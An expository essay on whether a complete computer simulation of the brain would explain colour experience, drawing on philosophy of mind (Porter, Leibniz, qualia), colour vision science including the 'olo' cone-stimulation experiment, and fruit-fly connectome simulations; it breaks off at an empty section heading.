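# Would a complete simulation of the brain explain colour experience?

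## The question, the argument and the terms it uses

Colour experience is what a person has when something looks coloured to them. Vision scientists can trace much of what leads up to it. Light reaches the eye, cells in the retina respond, signals travel to the visual areas of the brain, and the person becomes able to name, match and remember the colour. Philosophers have long disputed whether an account of this kind, however detailed, could explain how the colour looks. The dispute is clearest when the account leaves out no cause or effect, which is the reason for imagining a complete simulation, meaning a computer model that reproduces every causal relation among the parts of a brain, at whatever level of detail matters.

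Suppose a person looks at a blue patch while a computer runs a complete simulation of that person's brain, starting from the same signals that the person's eyes send. When the person says "blue, a little darker than the sky", the simulation produces the same words, and anyone can trace their causes back from the commands to the speech muscles as far as the retina. Whether the simulation would explain the person's experience of blue is a separate question from whether it would have such an experience itself, though people often confuse the two. A simulated storm can explain a real one without making anyone wet, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out, and the person's neighbour can see blue without explaining anyone's experience of it.

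### Where is the blue?

Mitchell Porter (2010) put the worry briefly in *Consciousness*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Physicists describe a world of particles, fields or quantum amplitudes, and computer scientists add states and programs. None of these is blue, yet people see blue, so there is blue somewhere in the world, at least in experience. Porter asked, "So: where's the blue?" and rejected some easy answers. Languages group the shades differently, but the shades exist however people group them. Wavelengths do not settle the question, because a person can see blue without any blue light if the right nerves fire. And an account of why someone says "blue", or sorts a patch with the sky, explains only that person's behaviour.

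Porter then listed the options for someone who believes current physics. They can trust that the answer will come some day, whether or not they admit that the problem looks insurmountable. They can deny that anything is really blue, which Porter took to be the philosopher Daniel Dennett's position. (Some commenters disputed this, reading Dennett as rejecting a private, ineffable something but keeping colour as a complicated property of the human visual system.) Or they can say that blueness is how it feels to have neurons firing in a certain pattern. Porter called this an unacknowledged form of dualism, the view that the mental is something besides the physical, because the physical description of neurons covers ions, membranes and electric fields, and a "feel" is an addition to it. Porter's own option, "reverse monism", started from experience instead. On this view, physics gives only the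 mathematical structure of the world, so some part of that structure may have been a description of experiences all along.

The best reply in the thread was that "blue" names a class. Human brains sort what they see into classes in much the same way, and "blue exists" means only that there are things which brains put in the blue class. On this view, physics needs no blue ingredient, just as it needs no chess ingredient to explain Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Porter agreed that brains sort things this way, but replied that whether a colour is nothing but such a class "is the issue".

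Porter seems right about that much. Another commenter described an electronic device that detects light at 450 terahertz and reports "red". The device sorts light, but hardly anyone would say it experiences red. Defenders of the class reply therefore have to say which kind of sorting counts as seeing a colour, presumably the kind connected with memory, attention, preference and speech. That view may well be correct, but the chess comparison cannot establish it, because playing chess just is making certain moves under certain rules, and the two sides dispute whether seeing blue is also a matter of what a system does.

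### Leibniz's mill

Leibniz raised this worry almost three centuries before the forum post. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, he imagined a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see pieces pushing against other pieces, but "never anything by which to explain a perception". Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

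Leibniz's mill is a forerunner of the argument about colour but not quite the same argument, because he was not thinking of how blue looks. A few sections earlier, he defines perception as a passing state that represents "a multitude in the unity", and he separates it from consciousness. *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets the mill in a way that is close to the colour argument. On this reading, the visitor observes the properties of the parts and the relations between them, and no explanation of perception follows from those.

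Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, argues that the mill illustrates what a mechanical explanation has to work with, namely sizes, shapes and motions, but adds no premise to Leibniz's argument. The step from "nobody can explain perception mechanically" to "no machine perceives" rests on a separate principle, that a body has no properties except those that follow from its essence. John Locke allowed an exception, since he thought God might add the power of thought to matter. Anyone who rejects the principle can accept everything the visitor sees and still hold that the mill perceives.

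Lodge quotes Leibniz's own warning, in a 1702 reply to Pierre Bayle, that being unable to conceive a thing does not prove it impossible, unless one shows where it conflicts with reason. The same point came up on the forum. Porter compared getting colour out of atoms with reaching a negative number by adding positive ones, and a commenter answered that people laid down the axioms of arithmetic themselves and know matter and neurons far less well. The commenter's reply is strong against the mill, because Leibniz's visitor sees only parts that push, and a brain has much else going on in it. It is weaker against a complete simulation, which by stipulation includes every causal relation and so leaves no undiscovered cause to appeal to. People might still have all the facts in front of them and not yet see what follows.

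### The argument in steps

With the simulation in place of the mill, the argument runs as follows.

1. A complete simulation captures all the causal relations among the parts of the person's brain, and its account of the brain consists of those relations.
2. Causal relations alone do not settle which colour quality a state has, or whether it has any.
3. The person's experience has a colour quality.
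4. So the simulation leaves something out.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. The simulation reproduces the brain's functional organisation, which is the pattern of causes and effects among its states, whatever those states are made of. One of these states is usually caused by light from blue things, and it leads the person to say "blue", to group the patch with the sky and to notice if somebody swaps it for a green one.

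The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Porter illustrated with an example. Suppose, to simplify, that all of a person's colour sensation at one moment is a filled disc with some shade at every point, and that three numbers (hue, saturation and intensity) specify each shade. Mathematically, this is a function that assigns three numbers to each point of the disc. A theory of the brain could include this function, with laws for what affects it and what it affects. Somebody could understand the theory without knowing that the function is the person's colour sensations. The theory consists of labelled states and rules for how they change one another, and the labels do not include how blue looks.

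A critic can reply that this shows only what the student fails to realise, and that the theory may still describe the sensations under an unfamiliar name. A similar exchange recurs over the well-known thought experiments about Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen a colour; zombies, who are physically identical to people but have no experience; and people whose colour experiences are swapped round compared with other people's.

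Premise 3 depends on what a colour quality is. Philosophers use *qualia* (singular *quale*) for what an experience is like for the person having it. A colour quality is the quale of a colour experience, as opposed to the light, the surface, the colour word or the neural signal. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, gives the example of staring at a bright turquoise patch in a paint store, which is very different from staring at a dull brown one. Tye distinguishes this broad use from narrower ones, in which qualia are features of inner pictures, features of experience that represent nothing, or properties that are nonphysical, indescribable and impossible to be wrong about. Someone can reject all of the narrower kinds and still agree that turquoise looks different from brown. Premise 3 requires only the broad use, so showing that no qualia are indescribable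 or impossible to be wrong about would not refute it.

### What would count as explaining

The conclusion that the simulation leaves something out depends on the difference between predicting and explaining. A child who has seen red litmus paper turn blue in soapy water can predict that it will do so again. A chemist who knows how the alkali changes the dye's absorption of light can explain why. The complete simulation can explain the person's words and actions as well as predict them, because it contains the mechanism that produces them.

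The most satisfying explanations are reductions, which show that the facts at one level follow from the facts at a lower one and leave nothing further to ask. For example, light from the daytime sky has a surplus of short wavelengths because air molecules scatter them more strongly than long ones. Nobody has given a similar reduction of how the sky looks to somebody. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws the same contrast between heat and pain. The discovery that heat is the average kinetic energy of molecules explains the nature of heat completely, but identifying pain with the firing of certain nerve fibres would leave open why pain feels as it does. Philosophers call this apparent failure of reduction the explanatory gap.

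On the forum, a commenter called Alicorn argued that it shouldn't matter that no particle is red, because no particle is a sweater either and nobody thinks sweaters are a mystery. Porter replied that anyone can see how an arrangement of atoms comes to have the size, shape and substance of a sweater, but nobody can see, even in principle, how an arrangement comes to have redness. Both sides accept that wholes have properties their parts lack. They disagree about whether redness follows from the arrangement, as being a sweater does, and that is the right question to focus on.

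### Which premise each option gives up

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists, including experience, is physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all physicalists must hold at least that the microphysical facts determine all the facts. On this view, a world identical to ours down to the last particle would also contain a person to whom the patch looked blue. The four-step argument does not refute this as it stands, because "leaves something out" may mean either that the simulation fails to make the quality intelligible or that the quality is an extra ingredient of the world. A physicalist can accept the first claim and deny the second.

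Eliminativists reject premise 3. They hold that colour qualities, as philosophers describe them, do not exist, and so the simulation has nothing to omit.

A bridging law states a connection between a type of physical or functional state and a type of experience, for instance "whoever is in brain state B sees blue". Some people read such a statement as an identity, as functionalists do when they say that seeing blue consists in having the right functional organisation. They reject premise 2, because on their view the causal relations do settle the quality, even if nobody could tell this from the relations alone. Others read the statement as a law of nature. They can accept all three premises and the conclusion, and then add the law to the simulation to supply what it lacks.

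Property dualists also accept the premises, and they take the conclusion to be about the world. They hold that experiences have properties in addition to the physical ones, though there is only one kind of substance. This requires a further premise, similar to Leibniz's principle, that what physical facts cannot explain is not physical. Porter's reverse monism does not fit neatly among the options. Porter accepts premise 2 for physics as physicists now write it, but places the quality inside the physical thing that the labels stand for.

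Laboratory data alone will not show whether eliminativism, identity theory or property dualism is correct. As Porter observed, neuroscience begins from correlations between brain events and experiences, and proponents of all three views can accept the same correlations.

### Three senses of "represent"

A neuroscientist may say that cells in the person's visual cortex represent blue. Whether this locates the blue that the person experiences depends on what "represent" means.

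In the most permissive sense, a state represents a colour if it carries information about it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, note that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the sensitivity of a neural response r to a feature s as I(s;r)/H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature beforehand and I(s;r) is the amount by which knowing the response reduces it. If a patch is equally likely to be any of eight colours, the uncertainty is three bits. A response that narrows the possibilities to two equally likely colours removes two of those bits, so the sensitivity is two thirds.

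A stronger sense requires that the rest of the brain use the state as a sign of the colour. Interventions can provide evidence of such use. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which interfering with cells in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain altered the animal's decisions about which way dots were moving. The counterpart for colour would be to alter the activity of some cells and find that the person now called the patch green. This sense also allows for error, which bare information does not. Someone who stares at something yellow and then looks at a white wall sees a bluish smudge, and it is natural to say that a state that stands for blue has occurred with nothing blue there.

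Researchers could settle both matters inside the complete simulation by computing the sensitivity of any group of simulated cells, changing those cells' activity and observing the effect.

In the remaining sense, which is the one in Porter's question, the colour quality is present in the person's experience. The representation problem is to say what in a physical description makes a state an experience of blue, rather than of another colour or of none. Some philosophers think this sense reduces to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* describes the view that qualitative character is itself a kind of representing, which would make the look of blue a matter of what a state stands for. Critics point to blurred vision and afterimages, whose character seems to go beyond anything they represent. Either way, the reduction needs an argument,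 because moving from "these cells carry information about blue" to "here is the experience of blue" without one only changes the meaning of a word.

### The order of judgement

To judge whether a complete simulation of the brain would explain colour experience, we should first decide whether we mean the ability to sort colours or the way colours look, because people who mean different things will talk past each other. We should then list everything the simulation explains about the person's words, memories and comparisons of colours. We can then ask whether anything is left to explain, by working out whether the causal facts, together with the relations among colours, already determine how a coloured patch looks to the person. If they do, the simulation explains the experience.

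If they do not, the judge has to compare the problems facing the three options. Eliminativists have to explain why the patch seems to look some way at all. Those who rely on bridging laws have to explain why this brain state goes with blue rather than green. Property dualists have to explain what the extra property does, given that the physical causes are already enough to make the person say "blue".

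Whether the simulation itself sees blue is a separate question that should be answered later, because a view about what the simulation explains does not settle it. Porter believed that experiences are part of the brain and help to cause what people do. He also believed that a simulated brain could talk about its experiences as people do without having any, partly because the same hardware can count as running many different computations, depending on how an observer groups its physical states.

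## Stating what has to be explained when someone sees blue

Someone who looks at a blue patch can do several things with what they see, some much easier to explain than others. An account of seeing blue has to cover the following, in rough order of difficulty.

1. Telling colours apart. The person sees an edge where the blue patch meets a green one of the same brightness. An explanation would trace the difference between the two lights through the eye and brain to the person's response. It would also show why some physically different lights look the same.
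2. Matching colours. Given three lamps with a dial on each, the person can mix a light that looks just like the patch. An explanation would predict where they set the dials.
3. Naming colours. The person says "blue". Here we would want to predict where, on the way from blue to green, the person changes words, and why speakers of another language change somewhere else.
4. Judging similarity. The patch looks more like a purple one than a yellow one. An explanation would start from what happens in the brain and derive the person's colour space, the map in which distance stands for how different two colours look.
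5. Purity. Most people can pick out a blue with no green or red in it, but every orange looks both reddish and yellowish. An explanation would find whatever sets the pure hues apart, whether in the brain or in what people learn.
6. The quality itself. The patch looks a certain way to the person, and not the way grass looks. This is the representation problem, and the standard is higher here. Someone who knew everything about the person's brain, but had never learned which brain states go with which experiences, should be able to work out how the patch looks.

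Vision scientists come close to meeting these standards for telling colours apart and matching them, but they are further off for naming them. *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography* (Goddard and Mullen, 2025) describes the computation by which the brain groups and names colours as still unknown. Purity is an awkward case for anyone who thinks science can explain people's reports of colours but never how colours look, because people can report a colour's purity and it is also part of how the colour looks.

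### Why blue is not a wavelength

Metamers, afterimages and the effects of surrounding colours are all evidence against the view that blue is light of about 470 nanometres and that seeing blue means detecting such light.

Metamers are physically different lights that look the same because they have the same effect on the cones, the retinal cells that serve colour vision. Most people have three types of cone, which absorb long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths best. Each type absorbs a wide range of wavelengths, so a little light that a cone absorbs well can have the same effect on it as a lot of light that it absorbs badly. The philosopher Steven Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, works through an example with figures from another philosopher, Austen Clark.

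| Light | Photons arriving | Absorbed by M cones | Absorbed by L cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 nm alone | 1,576 | 310 | 260 |
| 515 nm | 2,100 | 275 | 120 |
| 615 nm | 1,166 | 35 | 140 |
| 515 nm and 615 nm together | 3,266 | 310 | 260 |

A single yellowish-green light can match a mixture of green and orange-red light because both have the same effect on the M and L cones, and the S cones hardly respond to either. Later stages of the visual system cannot distinguish the two because the difference is lost in the retina. Once we know this, nothing is left to explain about why the lights match. For the same reason, blue paint and the blue pixels of a screen can look alike even when they send out very different mixtures of wavelengths.

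The same light can also look different at different times or in different places. If the person stares at the blue patch for half a minute and then looks at a grey wall, they see an orange or brownish smudge, although the wall sends the same light as before. As Horst notes, no mixture of spectral lights looks brown on its own, and brown appears only in contrast with other colours nearby. Edwin Land found that the colour of an area sometimes depends on whether the viewer takes it for an object.

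### From cones to a hue

If no single cone determines the colour, the information must lie in comparisons among cones. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented figures, that each cone type's response to a grey background is 1 and that the person's blue patch gives L = 0.80, M = 1.10 and S = 1.40.

Cells in the retina, and in the relay station between the eye and the cortex, respond mainly to two comparisons: L against M, and S against L and M together. For the patch these are

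L − M = 0.80 − 1.10 = −0.30

S − (L + M)/2 = 1.40 − 0.95 = 0.45

A graph can show both comparisons, with grey at the centre, the first comparison running from left to right and the second from bottom to top. The patch lies above and to the left of the centre. Its hue angle, which is its direction from the centre measured anticlockwise from the right, is about 124 degrees. Its distance from the centre, about 0.54, is a rough measure of how strong the colour is. If the patch became twice as bright, both differences would double but the angle would stay the same, so the angle is a better guide to hue than either difference alone.

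The exact angle depends on how we scale the two comparisons relative to each other, which the arithmetic doesn't determine. If we gave L − M twice the weight, the angle would be 143 degrees. But the patch stays in the upper left quarter whatever weights we choose, because the signs don't change.

Manalansan, Whitehead and Webster (2025), in *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, used a graph of this kind, scaled so that equal steps along the two axes were about equally easy to detect. Participants moved a pointer round a ring of colours until it reached a target such as the blue that was neither reddish nor greenish. The average settings were as follows.

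| Hue | Angle (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Purple | 96 |
| Pure blue | 140 |
| Blue-green | 182 |
| Pure green | 220 |
| Yellow-green | 272 |
| Pure yellow | 293 |
| Orange | 316 |
| Pure red | 350 |

Pure blue lies in the same quarter as the example patch. Of the pure hues, only red lies close to an axis (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), so a pure hue is not simply what people see when only one of the two comparisons departs from grey. A light that raises the S comparison alone looks purple. Pure red and pure green are 130 degrees apart, so they are not opposite each other. Rescaling the axes cannot move a hue onto an axis or make two hues opposite that were not opposite before.

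The hues are also unevenly spaced. Yellow-green and orange are 44 degrees apart, and the participants placed pure yellow between them. Elsewhere on the ring, 44 degrees only leads from purple to blue. In *Neural origins of hue asymmetries*, Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues (2026) point to the same rapid change of hue around yellow and take it as a sign that the brain transforms the cone comparisons at a later stage.

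The made-up figures also give a rough prediction of the patch's afterimage. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (Witzel, 2025) tested a model in which each type of cone loses sensitivity in proportion to its response to the patch. The signal from a grey wall afterwards is (grey − patch)/patch for each type. If the cones adapt completely, this comes to 0.25 for L, −0.09 for M and −0.29 for S. The two comparisons now give an angle of about 313 degrees, in the quarter where Manalansan and colleagues' participants put yellow, orange and red. Witzel's participants described the afterimage of blue as brown.

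The point exactly opposite the patch would be 304 degrees. Witzel used small departures like this from the exact opposite to distinguish the cone model from models in which afterimages are exact opposites. In one experiment, ten people matched the afterimages of 72 colours, and the departures the cone model predicted correlated at 0.88 with the ones they saw.

### What is left of Hering's theory

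Textbooks have long explained purity with the theory of Ewald Hering, a nineteenth-century physiologist. Hering noticed that nothing looks reddish green or bluish yellow, and proposed that the visual system builds every colour from the opposed pairs red and green, blue and yellow, and black and white. On this theory, a blue looks pure when the red–green process is in balance, so that only the blue–yellow process contributes to its hue. In the 1950s Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson measured this opposition by finding how much light of one hue cancels the opposite hue in another light. Colour scientists long treated these results as the main support for the theory, but some now question that interpretation, for example in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* (2023).

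Hering's theory combines a claim about how colours look with a claim about the brain, and the claim about the brain has more serious problems. Physiologists found cells that respond to L against M, and to S against both. The angles above show that these cells are not Hering's processes, although many people thought they were. According to *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* (2023), people still often confuse the cells with the processes, and there is no consensus on how or where the brain combines the cone signals into a hue.

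Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, looked for Hering's pairs in the cortex. They scanned ten people who were rating how red, yellow, green or blue a coloured spiral looked. In and around hV4, a colour-selective part of the visual cortex, the patterns of activity followed how similar the hues were, whatever the person was rating. Patterns like Hering's appeared in frontal and parietal areas that are not colour-selective when people merely look, and there they depended on the task. This is what we would expect if the pairs come from judging colours in those terms, but it doesn't rule out an inborn mechanism too fine for a scanner to detect.

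Evidence has also weakened the claim about how colours look. If pure hues had a privileged place in vision, they should stand out more than other colours, but *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* cites evidence that they do not, and that their location varies between people and between language groups. If one process governed both red and green, someone with an unusual pure green should have a correspondingly unusual pure red. Manalansan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two, or between blue and yellow. Their sample was small, but the result agrees with those from larger earlier samples. Afterimages also conflict with Hering's pairs, which imply that red should leave a green afterimage and green a red one. Witzel's participants called the afterimage of red blue and that of green pink, and Hering's model predicted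 the hues worst of all the models Witzel compared.

Some colour scientists conclude that the theory is wrong. They suggest that categories such as red and blue reflect what people need to do with colours rather than three inborn processes. Others keep the four hues as a description, since people can rate colours fairly easily by their redness, yellowness, greenness and blueness. Ambati and colleagues still describe the behavioural evidence for the theory as abundant. The description may well survive, but it doesn't explain purity without a mechanism behind it, and nobody has found one.

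### A colour outside the natural range

In ordinary vision no light can stimulate the M cones alone, because every wavelength they absorb also affects L cones, S cones or both. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, avoided this by aiming laser light at individual cones. They first identified the type of each of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small area of each participant's retina. Then they filmed the retina in nearly invisible infrared light to track the eye's movements, and fired about 100,000 pulses of visible light a second at chosen cones. The participant looked at a fixed point and saw a coloured square off to one side, nearly twice as wide as the full moon. Fong and colleagues called the colour seen when only M cones respond "olo".

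People saw a colour that only approached olo. The best fit to the data suggests that a third of the light that cones absorbed went to the target cones and two thirds to their neighbours.

Five people with normal colour vision made 222 matches, for olo and other colours. Three were co-authors, and the other two belonged to one of the laboratories but did not know the purpose of the study. None of the co-authors knew which condition they were seeing. The laser square alternated with an adjustable one at the same place on the retina, and participants turned dials until the two looked alike. To match olo with light of nearly a single wavelength, all five had to add white light to the laser square, and the matching lights were teals of 501 to 512 nanometres. Lights of a single wavelength are the most saturated that natural vision allows, so a colour that must be diluted to match them lies outside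 the natural range.

The participants called olo "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for the nearly single-wavelength lights of matching hue. In control trials, mixed randomly with the others, the pulses landed two cones away from their targets, and the square appeared in the laser's ordinary colour. There were only five participants, all insiders, but the control trials and the need for added white are hard to explain as effects of expectation.

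The experiment is also clear evidence that a hue is not a wavelength. Using a 543-nanometre laser, which ordinarily looks green, Fong and colleagues produced squares that ranged from orange through yellow and green to blue-green, just by changing which cones the light reached.

Fong and colleagues predicted much of this from physiology. They used the cones' sensitivities and the amount of stray light to calculate which colours each laser could produce. The 488-nanometre laser should produce a triangle of colours around its own colour, because all three cone types respond to its light. The 543-nanometre laser should produce only a line of colours, because the S cones hardly respond to it. The colour matches fitted these predictions. Fong and colleagues also predicted that olo would lie outside the natural range and that the misplaced pulses would bring back the laser's colour.

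The researchers could have partly predicted how olo looks. With M cones responding alone, both cone comparisons are negative, which puts olo in the lower left quarter of the graph, where people place blue-green and pure green. A very strong blue-green is therefore a reasonable guess, and it is roughly what the participants described. But the guess relies on what people have already said about nearby colours. The cone figures alone give a direction and a distance from grey, and someone who had only those figures could not tell whether the direction was that of blue-green or orange.

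Cone type doesn't explain why someone sees blue, because cone types don't have fixed colours. In an earlier study of single cones, *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*, Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018) found that stimulating most L and M cones produced a sensation of white, and that reports of blue came more often from M cones than from L cones.

Fong and colleagues touch on the same limit when they discuss gene therapy in squirrel monkeys. The therapy gave adult monkeys a third type of cone, and they then behaved like animals with three-cone colour vision, but the results could not show what the new colours were like for them. Fong and colleagues suggest using their lasers to imitate a new type of cone in people, who could describe what they saw. The experiment would be well worth doing, but a description is also behaviour, and a complete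 simulation of the participant would produce the same words. Descriptions also rely on the reader's own experience, since calling olo "teal" is informative only to someone who has seen teal.

### What vision science explains about how colours look

Horst went through the science of colour vision stage by stage, asking what each stage explained. He concluded that the science explains some facts about how colours look, though not the ones philosophers usually ask about. For example, someone who lacks one type of cone has less information about wavelength, so some lights that look different to other people look the same to them. We can work out which lights these are from the remaining cones. This is a fact about the shape of their colour space as well as about how well they sort things.

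Horst divides explanations of this kind into two parts. The first describes a mechanism and its structure, such as which lights have the same effect on it. The second is an assumption that colour experience depends on the states of that mechanism. Together, they imply that the experience has the same structure. Horst compares this with a generous act that consists in writing a cheque. If Jones wrote the cheque on 31 December, the generous act took place that day, even though writing a cheque is not enough to make an act generous.

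The assumption is a modest bridging law that links experience to a set of brain states without specifying which experience goes with which state. Horst leaves open whether the link is identity, causation or something else. Nobody has derived the law from the mechanism, so a sceptic could say that neuroscience alone has not explained the shape of colour space, and Horst would agree.

One of Horst's examples, from 2005, was that opponent cells in the retina explain why there is a pure yellow but no pure orange. Those cells can't be the explanation, because pure hues don't match what they respond to. This kind of explanation is still sound, though. If someone found a later stage of processing in which yellow was special and orange was not, the same assumption would carry that difference over to experience. Neuroscience could therefore explain why some hues look pure, even though it hasn't yet.

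Explaining the quality of a colour experience is different from explaining colour discrimination. Horst argues that once we know how the cones respond to two lights, it makes no sense to ask how they discriminate between them, because discriminating just is responding differently. It still makes sense to ask why things look red when certain cells fire. He imagines a Martian scientist with no experience of colour, who could derive every metamer from the anatomy of the eye but would find nothing there to suggest that people experience colour at all.

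Suppose we knew exactly what happens in the brain of a red-green colour-blind woman when she looks at a ripe tomato. We could predict that she will confuse its colour with that of some leaves. According to Horst, we could not predict whether the tomato looks to her the way red looks to other people, the way green does, or like neither. Clark disagrees. He holds that a complete description of how colours relate to one another is a complete account of how they look, although he admits there might be a problem if colour space were symmetrical.

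## What brain simulations reproduce, and what a complete one would add

Vision scientists can trace colour processing from the cones to the two comparisons of cone signals, but their knowledge of the later stages is patchy. A complete simulation would cover every stage up to what the person says. Nobody has built one for any animal, but existing simulations help clarify what "complete" must mean and how a model can behave convincingly while its internal workings are quite wrong.

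### How much detail

A model can copy a brain in more or less detail, and more detail takes more data.

| Level | What the model copies | Data it needs | With the blue patch in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The output for a given input | Records of what the person says and does | The words "blue, a little darker than the sky" |
| Computation | The steps from input to output, whatever carries them out | Responses to many carefully chosen stimuli | The two cone comparisons and the hue angle |
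| Spiking neurons | Each neuron, its connections and the timing of its electrical pulses (spikes) | A wiring map, the strength and sign of each connection, recordings of activity | Certain cells in the visual cortex firing |
| Molecules | Ion channels, receptors and chemical signals | The kinds, numbers and positions of the proteins in each cell | Ions crossing those cells' membranes |

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them because the same causes are at work inside it, at some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's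 brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The argument about blue needs a very good emulation in this sense.

A complete simulation must include whatever detail matters, so it also needs a rule for which details matter. A critic could object that some detail might affect how the patch looks without making any difference to what the brain does. To be fair to both sides, the test should be causal. A detail matters if changing it would change what other parts of the brain go on to do. Once an M cone has absorbed a photon, for example, the photon's wavelength has no further effect, so a simulation could start from the absorbed photons and leave out their wavelengths. A physical feature that affected nothing else in the brain would fail this test, but it is hard to see how a colour quality that depended on such a feature could prompt people to talk about colour qualities.

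Nobody has sorted the contents of a neuron into those a faithful model needs and those it can leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues list several things that such a model may or may not need, including glia (brain cells that are not neurons), gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond). If a faithful model turned out to need individual molecules, a complete simulation would have to include them.

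### A map of a fly

The fruit fly is the best case because it has colour vision and researchers have mapped its whole nervous system. Such a map, or connectome, lists the neurons and the connections (synapses) between them. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published one for a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 Berg, Beckett and colleagues, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, added a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counts 166,691 neurons and estimates that checking them took 44 person-years.

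"Complete" here means that the map includes essentially every neuron that people could trace, but not every connection. The software detected about 312 million points where a neuron receives a signal, and only 40.1% of these connections have a checked neuron at both ends. That is about 125 million, the total given in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

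A map isn't a simulation either. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. The simplest remedy, which Philip Shiu and colleagues used in 2024, is to treat all neurons as alike and to multiply every synapse count by the same constant. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, applied this recipe to the male map and to a female one that also includes the nerve cord. Each simulated neuron follows the equation

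τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. In the female fly, each spike from a neighbour raises or lowers g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, depending on the neighbour's transmitter. Solving the equation shows that a sudden input raises v by at most about 0.16 of what it adds to g, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The neurons in the model differ only in their wiring.

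Muñoz Arias connected this crude model to a simulated body, and sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in all five runs with each map. Pushing a leg joint made the neurons that resist the push more active. Feeding stopped when Muñoz Arias shuffled the connections across the whole nervous system, but it continued when cells only swapped partners within a cell type.

The simulated fly could not stand up. It never coordinated its six legs into a walk, and in free flight it tipped over within a quarter of a second. Its proboscis did not respond to sugar on its feet, although a real fly's does. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, which the simulated nervous system could steer, to make the fly walk and fly stably. The missing features may include true synaptic strengths, neuromodulation, gap junctions and a more accurate body.

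Other simulated flies of 2026 also rely on engineers' help. After the male map came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing video games, and Mineault looked at the code where it was available. Most of these demonstrations had no full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of one, a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it had over-learned a single track and made little use of visual input. A more serious attempt, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), builds the brain's wiring into the controller that moves a simulated body.

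### The fly's colour circuit

Muñoz Arias's fly results don't concern colour, but there is a good model of the part of the fly's brain that processes it. Flies have four types of receptor for colour vision, one more than most people, and they respond best to short ultraviolet, longer ultraviolet, blue and green light. *Hue selectivity from recurrent circuitry in Drosophila* (Christenson, Sanz Diez and colleagues, 2024) describes each light by its effect on the four types, at a fixed total intensity. This gives a three-dimensional version of the graph of cone comparisons, with white at the centre. Hue is still the direction from the centre, but specifying it now takes two angles.

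They then showed flies mixtures of light from six coloured lamps while recording from cells one or two connections beyond the receptors. Two types of cell, Tm5a and Tm5b, responded only to a narrow range of hues. A third type, Tm20, responded to a wider range of hues, but its response depended little on how saturated the colour was.

Cells that only add up their inputs can't do this. Such a cell's response is proportional to s cos θ, where s is the colour's saturation and θ is the angle between the colour and the direction that excites the cell most. A colour of saturation 1 that lies 60 degrees off gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a colour of saturation 0.5 in the right direction gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. So the cell responds equally to a vivid colour of the wrong hue and a pale one of the right hue. Putting a threshold or a ceiling on its output doesn't help, because the two colours still produce equal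 outputs. Input from cells tuned to other directions can help, if those cells have thresholds or ceilings of their own.

The fly's wiring supplies such input through loops. The Tm cells connect to one another, directly and through intermediate cells, so each cell's response depends on the others' responses. Christenson and colleagues built a model of the circuit in which each cell adds up its inputs and has a maximum output. They took the relative strengths of the connections onto the Tm cells from synapse counts and fitted a few remaining numbers to their recordings. The model reproduced the narrow responses, and did so significantly better than versions with random connection strengths. When they removed the loops between Tm cells from the model, the responses of Tm5a, Tm5b and Tm20 became broad.

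Next they tested the prediction in living flies by using a toxin to block the output of one cell type at a time while recording from those same cells. The responses of Tm5a, Tm5b and Tm20 broadened, as in the model. The tuning of Tm5c stayed the same, as the model had predicted.

This is a causal explanation of a step in colour vision, and a complete simulation of a human brain would contain thousands more like it. But "hue" in this work means a direction in a space of absorbed photons, and Christenson and colleagues write that it is unclear what the cells' selectivity corresponds to in the fly's visual experience. As with the monkeys that gained a third type of cone, better behavioural experiments could show how the fly uses these signals but not what the colours are like for it.

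### Predicting activity from wiring and a task

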